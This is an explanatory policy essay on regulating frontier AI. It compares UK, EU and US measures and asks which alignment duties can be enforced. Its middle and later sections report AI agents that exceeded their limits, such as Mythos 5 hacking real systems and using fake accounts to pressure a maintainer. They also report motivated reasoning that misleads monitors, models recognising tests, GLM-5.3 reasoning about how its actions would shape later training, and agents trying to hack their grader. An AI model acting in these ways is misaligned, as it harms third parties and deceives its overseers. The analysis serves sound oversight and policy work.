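NIH could impose its rules on whole campuses because universities could not easily replace its money. Frontier developers get their money from investors and customers. If AISI required every Alignment Project grantee to follow strict containment rules, the rules would bind a few dozen research teams, most of which do not train frontier models. To gain similar leverage over developers, a government has to offer something else they need.

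Public computing power is unlikely to give governments much leverage over leading AI developers, even though developers never seem to have enough of it. Britain's most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 advanced chips, while leading developers train models on clusters of 100,000 or more. Public machines therefore attract universities and small companies, and Britain and the United States use them to support safety research rather than to bind developers. The Alignment Project offers computing time with its grants. The National AI Research Resource, an American pilot scheme that shares computers with academics, made safe and trustworthy AI the theme of its first call for projects in 2024.

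A state can also attach terms to an investment. The Treasury is putting another £60 million into its Sovereign AI Fund, which buys stakes in British AI companies. The fund could easily write safety terms into those deals, but the terms would apply to young firms, most of which are far from the frontier of AI development.

Government-funded research can depend on frontier AI companies. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, but the lab will rely on firms the government may one day need to regulate.

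Procurement gives governments more influence because developers want ministries and armies as customers. Since April 2025, the White House budget office has required federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as systems used in benefits decisions, before using it. This protects people from bad agency decisions, but it doesn't govern how a developer trains a model or what the model does inside the company. In December 2025, the office added contract terms meant to make language models truthful and politically neutral, which is a different goal from keeping them under control.

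*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, contrasts the rules for AI with those for weapons the Pentagon buys. A new weapon must pass safety reviews and independent tests, and government staff work in the contractors' factories during production. AI has no equivalent rules, although the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI into military and intelligence work. The proposal would have government agencies sort AI models into hazard levels, much as they already do with nuclear facilities and dangerous germs, and place independent examiners inside AI companies.

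A buyer can also use its influence to loosen safeguards. In February 2026 the Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop contractual limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and moved to cut the company off when it refused. Safety conditions in contracts therefore depend on the buyer's interest in safety, and a military customer has other priorities.

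*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests a more modest option for Britain, in which AISI would help set requirements for firms that check AI systems used in critical national infrastructure. The national accreditation body could then certify the firms that meet them. Power stations and hospitals would have a list of competent inspectors, and developers that wanted to sell to them would have a reason to give those inspectors access. The scheme would cover a model only when someone in Britain wanted to use it in critical infrastructure, and the checks would come after training.

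### A British institute without legal powers

AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees to share it, but this arrangement has often worked. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models. Other countries have copied it, and it has recruited skilled people into government at lower salaries than companies pay.

Labour, which won the general election of July 2024, had promised in its manifesto to go further, with "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, planned a bill that would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The government kept postponing the bill, and the plan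 lapsed.

In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models before their launch, but that the company had released them anyway. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records the speaker's request for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister answered that AISI had tested both models beforehand, which was true but did not address what happens after testing. The developer may have fixed the faults or judged them tolerable, but AISI could not have overruled it in either case.

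In September, AISI's access to new models was interrupted. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* mentions a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Politico then reported that the White House had asked leading American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, but that is a long delay when a company may release a model within weeks of finishing it.

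A British testing law might not have prevented this. The developers and their computers are mostly in the United States, and a company facing conflicting demands from the two governments would probably obey its own. Britain could keep an untested model off its market, but that would be a serious threat only if the company cared enough about British customers. It could do even less about a Chinese model whose developer had already published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. A law would still help in ordinary times. Developers could not quietly stop cooperating, and a foreign government would have to ask them to break the law rather than just end voluntary cooperation.

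*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British policy. The state cannot compel access to a model, require developers to report incidents or halt a release. It also has not defined what level of risk is acceptable, which officials would need to know to decide whether to halt a release. The MPs recommend overlapping measures, including an international convention and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

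Voluntary cooperation falls short in areas such as incident reporting. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) hacked a German website in May. OpenAI officials had known about the hack for weeks when Reuters broke the story in September. A company that discovers such an incident has good reason to investigate quietly before reporting it. A legal deadline would have forced OpenAI to tell the authorities during its investigation.

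Ministers have wavered about legislation. At the Labour Party conference in late September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, because it lacked the data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. A lawyer told Breese that the minister was overstating English law. A company that trains on unlicensed text risks a civil suit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Copyright law also would not stop a model trained abroad from being sold in Britain.

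By 12 October the minister was firmer, promising in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026). He compared AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He argued that earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Narayan used the comparison to support building expertise, but it supports legal powers just as well, because the Factory Act of 1833 allowed inspectors to enter any working mill without the owner's consent.

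AISI's assessment became public on 30 November. Its two directors had briefed the prime minister on the growing risks in a letter dated the day before, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as saying that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". They saw no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, and warned that AI that improves itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

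The letter is a strong argument for more research, since the people who test the safeguards doubt they will last, but also against relying on research alone, because the directors fear that the technology is moving faster than the research. The directors do not claim to know how likely a disaster is, so ministers cannot get a figure from the letter for p in the solvent calculation. They do have reason to think that d, the share of the harm that becomes unavoidable during a study, is rising.

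Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, responded with a diplomatic plan. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Its four principles are that people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, developers should report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage risks, and AI should serve good ends such as medicine. AISI will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

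The British government plans to seek agreement on international principles before introducing any AI bill, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it has set no timetable for one. The summit is set for November 2027, but Burnham accepted that governments may have to act sooner. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is closer to becoming law, would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would help a hospital attacked by an AI agent, but Burnham conceded that it does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

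There is a fair case for this order, because developers sell the same model in many countries and one set of tests would cost less than twenty. But international agreements usually start from rules that some countries have already tried. The United States, for example, had banned most CFC spray cans nine years before the Montreal Protocol. If Britain wants other countries to accept independent testing, a working British law would be better evidence than a set of principles.

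*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Burnham to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach.

Supporters of a testing law disagree about who should enforce it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on data and AI, wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should not become a regulator, because it would lose its standing as a trusted technical body. The two positions are compatible if AISI runs the tests and a separate body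 makes the decisions. Companies might still become more guarded with AISI's scientists once a bad result could delay a product. That risk seems acceptable, because without enforcement, tests protect the public only when developers choose to act on the results.

The Tony Blair Institute also recommends that the act leave technical details, such as thresholds and testing methods, to a competent authority. The contrast in British embryo law between the flexible list of research purposes and the fixed 14-day limit supports this approach.

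### European law and the research exemption

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, though the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, partly by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

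The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, take the model off the European market. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. British MPs say their own country lacks these powers. The powers go well beyond producing evidence, because a bad result can lead to a ban.

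Much of the detail is in a code of practice that independent experts drew up in 2025. Developers may show that they comply with the Act by following the code or by other means. The code names loss of control as one of the risks they must assess. The Commission can have the code updated without new legislation, but it could not update the European definition of a modified organism that way.

The biggest dispute is about the Act's exemption for research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The drafters wanted to spare laboratories paperwork on experiments that would never affect the public. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other people's systems. By October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates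 OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers replied that the exemption covers such tests.

This argument follows the literal wording of the exemption. The Commission has answers, but none is conclusive. The Act does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", and an agent that has broken into a stranger's computer is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in fits that definition poorly. The Commission can also point to its guidance, under which a developer's duty to manage systemic risk lasts for a model's whole life, starting with the main training run. A court may give that guidance less weight than the text of the Act.

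The outcome may depend on which model each company was testing. If the model was already on sale in Europe, the developer had to assess its risks and could hardly avoid that duty by running the model in a laboratory. The exemption is a much stronger defence if nobody outside the company had ever used the model, but in neither case is it a defence to a charge of computer crime under national law.

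Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The case will test the AI Act drafters' assumption that a model becomes dangerous when people start using it. That is doubtful for misalignment, because developers give their newest models to their own staff first, often with more freedom and fewer safeguards than customers get. British drafters made a similar mistake in 1990, when they assumed that every embryo came from fertilisation.

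### State laws in California and New York

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) a year after Newsom vetoed the earlier bill. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new frontier model before releasing it. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

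| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Those whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Those that train above 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year | Much the same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
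| Power to take a model off the market | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The state laws mainly require developers to produce evidence, which suits a risk that nobody can yet measure well. The penalties are small for companies of this size, which could easily afford a $1 million fine for concealing a serious incident. They would probably worry more about the damage to their reputation if an employee revealed the breach, so the protection for whistleblowers may matter as much as the fine.

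California's rules cover developers' internal use of their models, which the European exemption may leave out. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from that use. They must also report certain incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks out of a test and defaces a website may not meet that standard, even though engineers would learn a great deal from the incident.

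### Washington's order, export controls and draft laws

Federal policy changed abruptly in June 2026. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

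Export controls let officials require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or shares them with foreigners. They are a powerful tool against a company that serves customers worldwide from the same computers. Officials can also impose them quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of these decisions from the public notice and comment that ordinary regulations need. But Congress wrote the law to protect national security and foreign policy, and it contains no standard for deciding whether a model is aligned.

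Lawfare's article calls the result a licensing system in practice. That description seems fair, because a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks will not treat a request for early access as optional. The system lacks published criteria. NIH's gain-of-function policy was vaguely worded, but scientists could at least read it and argue about it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that officials would not disclose how the AI framework works. Developers therefore cannot tell what would make a model acceptable, and outside researchers learn nothing from the tests.

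The episode shows that a government can impose binding controls within days if it already has the legal powers. But in acting that fast, the government sacrificed the things that make a rule correctable, such as stated reasons, a right of appeal and evidence that others can check.

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. In early September, Irwin found it preoccupied with other matters despite a series of incidents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced a bill to ban superintelligence. On 16 September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Its members argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose.

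The coalition also asked Congress to let states go beyond any federal rules. Draft legislation would instead bar state AI laws for three years. Supporters of a bar reasonably argue that because a developer trains one model for the whole country, the strictest state can set the rule for every state, and that fifty different reporting forms would create more work without providing more information. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year bar, which suggests how unpopular the idea was when Congress offered nothing to replace state laws.

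In December 2025, President Trump also signed an order to discourage state AI rules by withholding some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws officials considered too burdensome. This may be the most forceful funding condition that any government has applied to AI, but it works against safety rules, and it applies to states, which depend on federal money in a way that frontier developers do not.

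A three-year bar on state rules would be easier to defend if the same act created federal duties at least as strong as California's. Regulators would then keep receiving reports, and companies would have one set of reporting rules to follow. Without such duties, states would lose their power to demand evidence during the years when AISI's directors expect control to become harder. The bar would also last longer than the two years in which OpenAI aims to have its systems take over the work of an AI researcher.

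## Which alignment concerns can be written into a rule

A legislature worried about misaligned AI could order developers to report accidents, or it could order them to build models that never cause one. Officials could enforce a reporting duty today, but they would have no way of telling who had built a harmless model. An enforceable rule has to meet four requirements:

- It names conduct, such as filing a report, or a property that someone can measure, such as the pressure a boiler withstands.
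- If compliance depends on a test, the test exists and people know roughly how often it gives the wrong answer.
- The company is able to comply.
- A regulator can check whether it has complied.

The drug law of 1962 met these requirements, but the steamboat law of 1838 did not, because it set no standard that a boiler had to meet to pass inspection. The table applies the requirements to five duties that a law might place on AI developers.

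| Duty | Conduct or measurable property? | Test with a roughly known error rate? | Can developers comply? | Can a regulator check? | Enforceable now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Yes, if the law defines "serious" | None needed | Yes, for incidents they find | Partly, from logs, victims and employees | Yes |
| Contain AI agents during testing | Yes, a list of precautions | Yes, ordinary security testing | Yes, at some cost to realism | Yes, by inspection | Yes |
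| Publish alignment assessments | Yes, publication | None needed | Yes | Yes for the contents, less easily for the quality | Yes |
| Pass a specified evaluation before release | Yes, a score | No, models may recognise the test | Yes, but perhaps only by learning the test | The score, but not what it means | Only to catch gross failures |
| "The model must be aligned" | No | No | Nobody could show that they had | No | No |

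People at a company can handle reporting, containment and publication well or badly, whether or not the model is aligned. Some governments already require versions of these practices.

### Duties that govern conduct

A reporting duty can be written with few assumptions about alignment, as an accident at UK AISI illustrates. In July 2026 the institute was testing whether several models could break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI published these facts on 4 August, more than two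 months before it published an explanation of the model's behaviour.

A statute could define a reportable incident in equally plain terms, as any attempt by an AI agent to enter or alter someone else's computer system without permission. Nobody would have to decide what the model intended or whether the incident made a catastrophe more likely.

Finding the incidents is harder. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and in July disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A developer that searched less carefully would have had less to report, so a duty only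 to report incidents would reward companies for not looking. The duty should therefore also require developers to keep logs and search them, and an inspector can check that they do.

Containment failed in these incidents for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected. AISI had deliberately switched internet access on, its standard practice at the time (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). The safeguards that normally stop a released model from hacking were also off, because the testers wanted to see everything it could do. UK AISI now accepts, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

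Biologists could follow the containment rules for recombinant DNA without knowing whether an organism was dangerous. A law on AI testing could work the same way, requiring developers and their contractors to block access to the live internet by default, monitor each run and keep someone on hand to stop it. Security engineers could check the barriers by trying to break through them. The law should specify precautions instead of demanding perfect containment, because no company can guarantee that a model with strong hacking skills will never find a gap.

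Strict containment does have a cost. A sealed test needs an imitation internet, and a model that notices the imitation may behave differently.

A developer can comply with a duty to publish an alignment assessment even when the results are bad. The regulator can check that the document exists and covers what the law lists, so the list matters. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's published report on Mythos 5.2 gives how often the model's awareness of being tested shaped its choices, but hardly estimates how much this changed its behaviour. A rule could explicitly require that estimate. It could also require sharing the transcripts with an auditor, as AISI shared its own with METR, an independent testing organisation.

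### Replaying the attack

A rule that requires a model to pass an evaluation before release is only as effective as the evaluation. AISI's October investigation of Mythos 5 provides some of the best current evidence on what such evaluations can and cannot detect.

During the original attack, Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped it. On a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced its misleading wording, and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then resumed its task for up to 50 turns,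 while a simulator with no internet access generated the responses to its actions. In separate runs, the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not described an attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in each of 25 runs. With an added section telling it not to attack, it attacked anyway in three of 25 runs.

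Mythos 5 would therefore have scored well for judgement on an exam made up of questions. Five of the six other Anthropic and OpenAI models in the comparison showed the same gap, often attacking in circumstances where they said an attack would cause real harm. Only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would hurt a real person, the gap was clear in only three models. A regulator drafting a test would have to choose a wording without knowing which best predicts behaviour.

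The researchers also read the reasoning that models write out as they work. In runs where a model attacked, it mentioned possible harm to real people or systems only 11 to 57 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for saying no. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers found 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when the reasoning was bad, but they did not have the training data to confirm this.

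Such arguments can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that its monitoring system would probably have missed one of its incidents because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate. More generally, AISI has found that models' visible reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for oversight.

### Why a good score is hard to interpret

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the attack was a one-off by placing eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a clearly stated target. They ran each exercise two to five times per model and counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as the maintainer of an unrelated project.

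| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
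| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 would both have passed a rule that required a score of zero. But GPT-5.5 avoided attacking mostly because it predicted that the attack would fail, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model wrote so much that it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

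The newer Anthropic models may have scored low because training had improved their behaviour, or because they had recognised the test. They considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about them.

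Anthropic measures this awareness differently, by looking for signs inside the model that it regards a situation as a test and lets that affect a choice. It found these signs in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5, according to figures quoted by cheema.

A model's beliefs can also make it score worse than it should. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra described the results of its actions as fabricated, so some of its attacks may have reflected a correct belief that nobody could get hurt. AISI still advises testers to take such behaviour seriously, because Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated when it attacked a real person.

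Researchers cannot always tell whether a model thinks it is being tested. OpenAI found that after intensive training, some models reasoned so elaborately about what a test might reward that researchers struggled to judge this. A model could also recognise an alignment test but misjudge what the testers want, for example by concluding that it should follow every instruction when they want it to refuse a dangerous one.

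Officials knew how often the study of the imaginary solvent missed a real danger, so they could judge how far to trust a clean result. They cannot judge this for an alignment test, because estimating how many misaligned models pass would require another, reliable way to identify misaligned models. A mandatory pass mark therefore fails the requirement that people roughly know the test's error rate.

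A finding from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, suggests that a final examination may also come too late. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that occasionally reasoned about how its actions would influence later training. For example, it considered that a bad action might be rewarded and so become more common in future models. The researchers noticed this while reading transcripts of routine tests that mentioned neither training nor future models.

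GLM-5.3 seemed to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well throughout training, keep those goals unchanged, and act on them after release. Højmark and Newman do not report that GLM-5.3 did this. They recommend that testers examine models during training as well as at the end. They also urge developers who find such reasoning to disclose it, which a law could require now.

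### What "aligned" would mean in a statute

A general duty to produce an aligned model would spare the state from choosing a test, but everyone would have to guess what the duty required. Developers and users may want different things from the same model, and a company can't prove that a model will pursue anyone's intentions in untested situations. A regulator also couldn't tell the company what to change. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, December 2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait, such as a form of misbehaviour, more common. It notes that qualitative arguments still dominate the subject.

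Legislatures do pass broad duties, and some work. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act relies on three levels of detail. The Act sets a general obligation, standards and guidance interpret it for particular uses, and engineers turn the interpretation into software requirements and tests. The paper argues that some vagueness at the start is useful, because companies, auditors and officials learn what an obligation should mean by trying to apply it. That argument works for a duty to manage risk, since people can already agree on many sensible precautions. But a duty to be aligned would leave engineers with no accepted test to use at the third level.

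A rule can partly address misalignment by requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent misaligned behaviour. A court could then compare a company's precautions with what competent developers normally do. Because the rule regulates the developer's conduct, a careful company could comply even if its model later misbehaved.

### Training to the test

Suppose a legislature nevertheless requires models to pass a particular alignment test. A developer with billions of dollars at stake will keep adjusting a model until it passes. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, which may be a real improvement in alignment or a better ability to recognise the test. In time, the score may stop measuring the property that legislators cared about.

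This can happen without any intention to cheat. Suppose a test passes every safe model and wrongly passes one unsafe model in ten. It will probably stop a developer who submits an unsafe model once. But if the developer submits ten retrained versions without fixing the underlying fault, and each has an independent one in ten chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 65 per cent. The test's error rate before the rule would then be a poor guide to how often unsafe models reached the public after it.

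Companies could also exploit the way a rule combines several tests. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove that a regulator who sees only a system's outputs can reliably deter every non-compliant company without driving out any compliant one only if any random mixture of failing systems also counts as failing. Many checklists break this condition. For example, a rule might require a model to score more than 70 on both a test of honesty and a test of staying within its instructions. One model scores 100 and 50, and another scores 50 and 100, so both fail. A company that sends each request to one of them at random will average 75 on both tests and pass without repairing either model. A regulator who sees only the averages can close this loophole only by also refusing a single model that scores 75 on both.

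A premature test requirement would also be hard to remove. Companies that had built their training around the official score would have reason to defend it, and a regulator might not want to admit that its certificates meant little. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues warn that fixing regulatory instruments too early can cut short the learning needed to improve them.

### Using imperfect tests

These objections apply mainly to treating a pass as proof of safety. A failure can still be informative, as it was when a boiler split under pressure. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of AISI's simulated runs. Officials could ask for an explanation before such a model went on sale, even without a precise error rate.

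A law could use alignment tests to catch misaligned models. A very bad result would delay release until the developer had investigated it. A good result would not shield the company from further questions or from liability. Regulators would keep some scenarios secret, replace them often, and count every attempt at the tests. A developer could argue that its model misbehaved only because it recognised the simulation, but it would have to support that argument with a more realistic test. This approach would catch only obvious failures, and a model good enough at recognising tests could still pass.

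Rules about process do not depend on any single score. Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment review before letting agents based on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, work widely inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. The institute still wants tests before release, but would put more weight on releasing models in stages, monitoring them, handling incidents and renewing permission periodically. An inspector can check whether a company has done each of these.

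A legislature can also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer chooses the evidence and has to defend it. If researchers discover that models can recognise a popular test, developers must find better evidence, but the legislature doesn't have to amend the law.

Safety cases only partly remove the difficulty. A regulator can easily check that a company has submitted one, but if it can also block a release because the argument is weak, its staff have to judge whether the model is aligned well enough. A polished document may persuade them, and two officials may reach different conclusions. The advantage over a fixed score is that an expert can ask about the weakest step in the argument, including whether the model detected that it was being tested. The quality of the regulator's staff and their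 access to the model therefore matter more than the exact wording of the duty.

### Defining research and certifying models

Legislators would also have to say which activities the law covers, and "research" is a poor boundary. One training run can produce a scientific paper, a tool for the company's staff and a product. Alignment researchers sometimes train models to misbehave so they can study the causes. A law that exempts research may leave dangerous tests unregulated, as Europe's may have done, but restricting research may stop people from looking for a remedy.

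A rule restricting the publication of AI research could also be unconstitutional in the United States. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a proposal to classify dangerous AI research, much as the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear research. They expect courts to treat this as a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before publication that is presumed unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. That would be hard to prove while it was still funding research to understand the risk.

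Whether software is protected speech is unsettled. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export an encryption program he had written as academic work. A federal district court agreed that software could be protected speech, but the Supreme Court never considered the case. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. A duty that applies when someone releases weights or connects an agent to the internet would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than a ban on publishing a method, and it would not require a definition of research.

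Mark and Scher believe courts would probably accept a certification system for approving models before release if Congress created it by statute. Existing agencies could not simply take on this power themselves, because American courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance. The usual procedure for writing regulations may also be too slow for AI.

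An agency with the legal power to certify models would still need grounds to grant or refuse a certificate. Mark and Scher point to aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and separately approves the manufacture of copies. Engineers know what loads a wing must bear, and a properly built copy will bear the same loads. Copying an AI model exactly is easy, but developers may change its instructions, its tools and even its weights after release. In the AISI experiments, a model could also give a sound judgement when asked a question but ignore it in the middle of a long task. A useful certificate would have to specify the tasks and tools it covered, and the developer would have to apply again after any substantial change.

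## What should trigger a move from research to regulation

A legislature could impose the duties that are already enforceable, such as reporting incidents and containing tests, and leave stricter rules until researchers know more. But it could wait indefinitely unless it first decides how much they need to know. It can do this by setting a trigger, which is an event or measurement, named in advance, that moves the government from one policy to the next.

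### Five kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Who measures it | Who can dispute it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a stated capability | Usually the developer | Anyone who doubts the tests, including the developer | The threshold is vague, and a model may hover near it for months |
| A stated kind of incident occurs | The developer or the victim | The developer, over the cause and the seriousness | The signal comes after the harm, or nobody looks for it |
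| Researchers validate a test | Scientists and standards bodies | The companies that the test would restrict | The test never arrives |
| A date passes | Nobody needs to | The legislature, by voting to move it | The rule ignores the evidence, or the legislature keeps postponing it |
| A named scientific body reports a danger | The body's experts | Other experts, and companies in court | Nobody has to act on the report |

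Congress passed the boiler act of 1838 and the drug law of 1962 after disasters. A disaster is evidence that few people dispute, but it comes too late for its victims. Officials can learn almost as much from a near miss, and AI developers had several in the summer of 2026. In the most serious, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet.

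*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that the companies had not yet released the models involved in that summer's attacks. A law that took effect only on a model's release would have missed them. The paper also cites a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. If every incident counted, the trigger would be met constantly, so a law has to define which incidents matter by what the agent did rather than what caused it.

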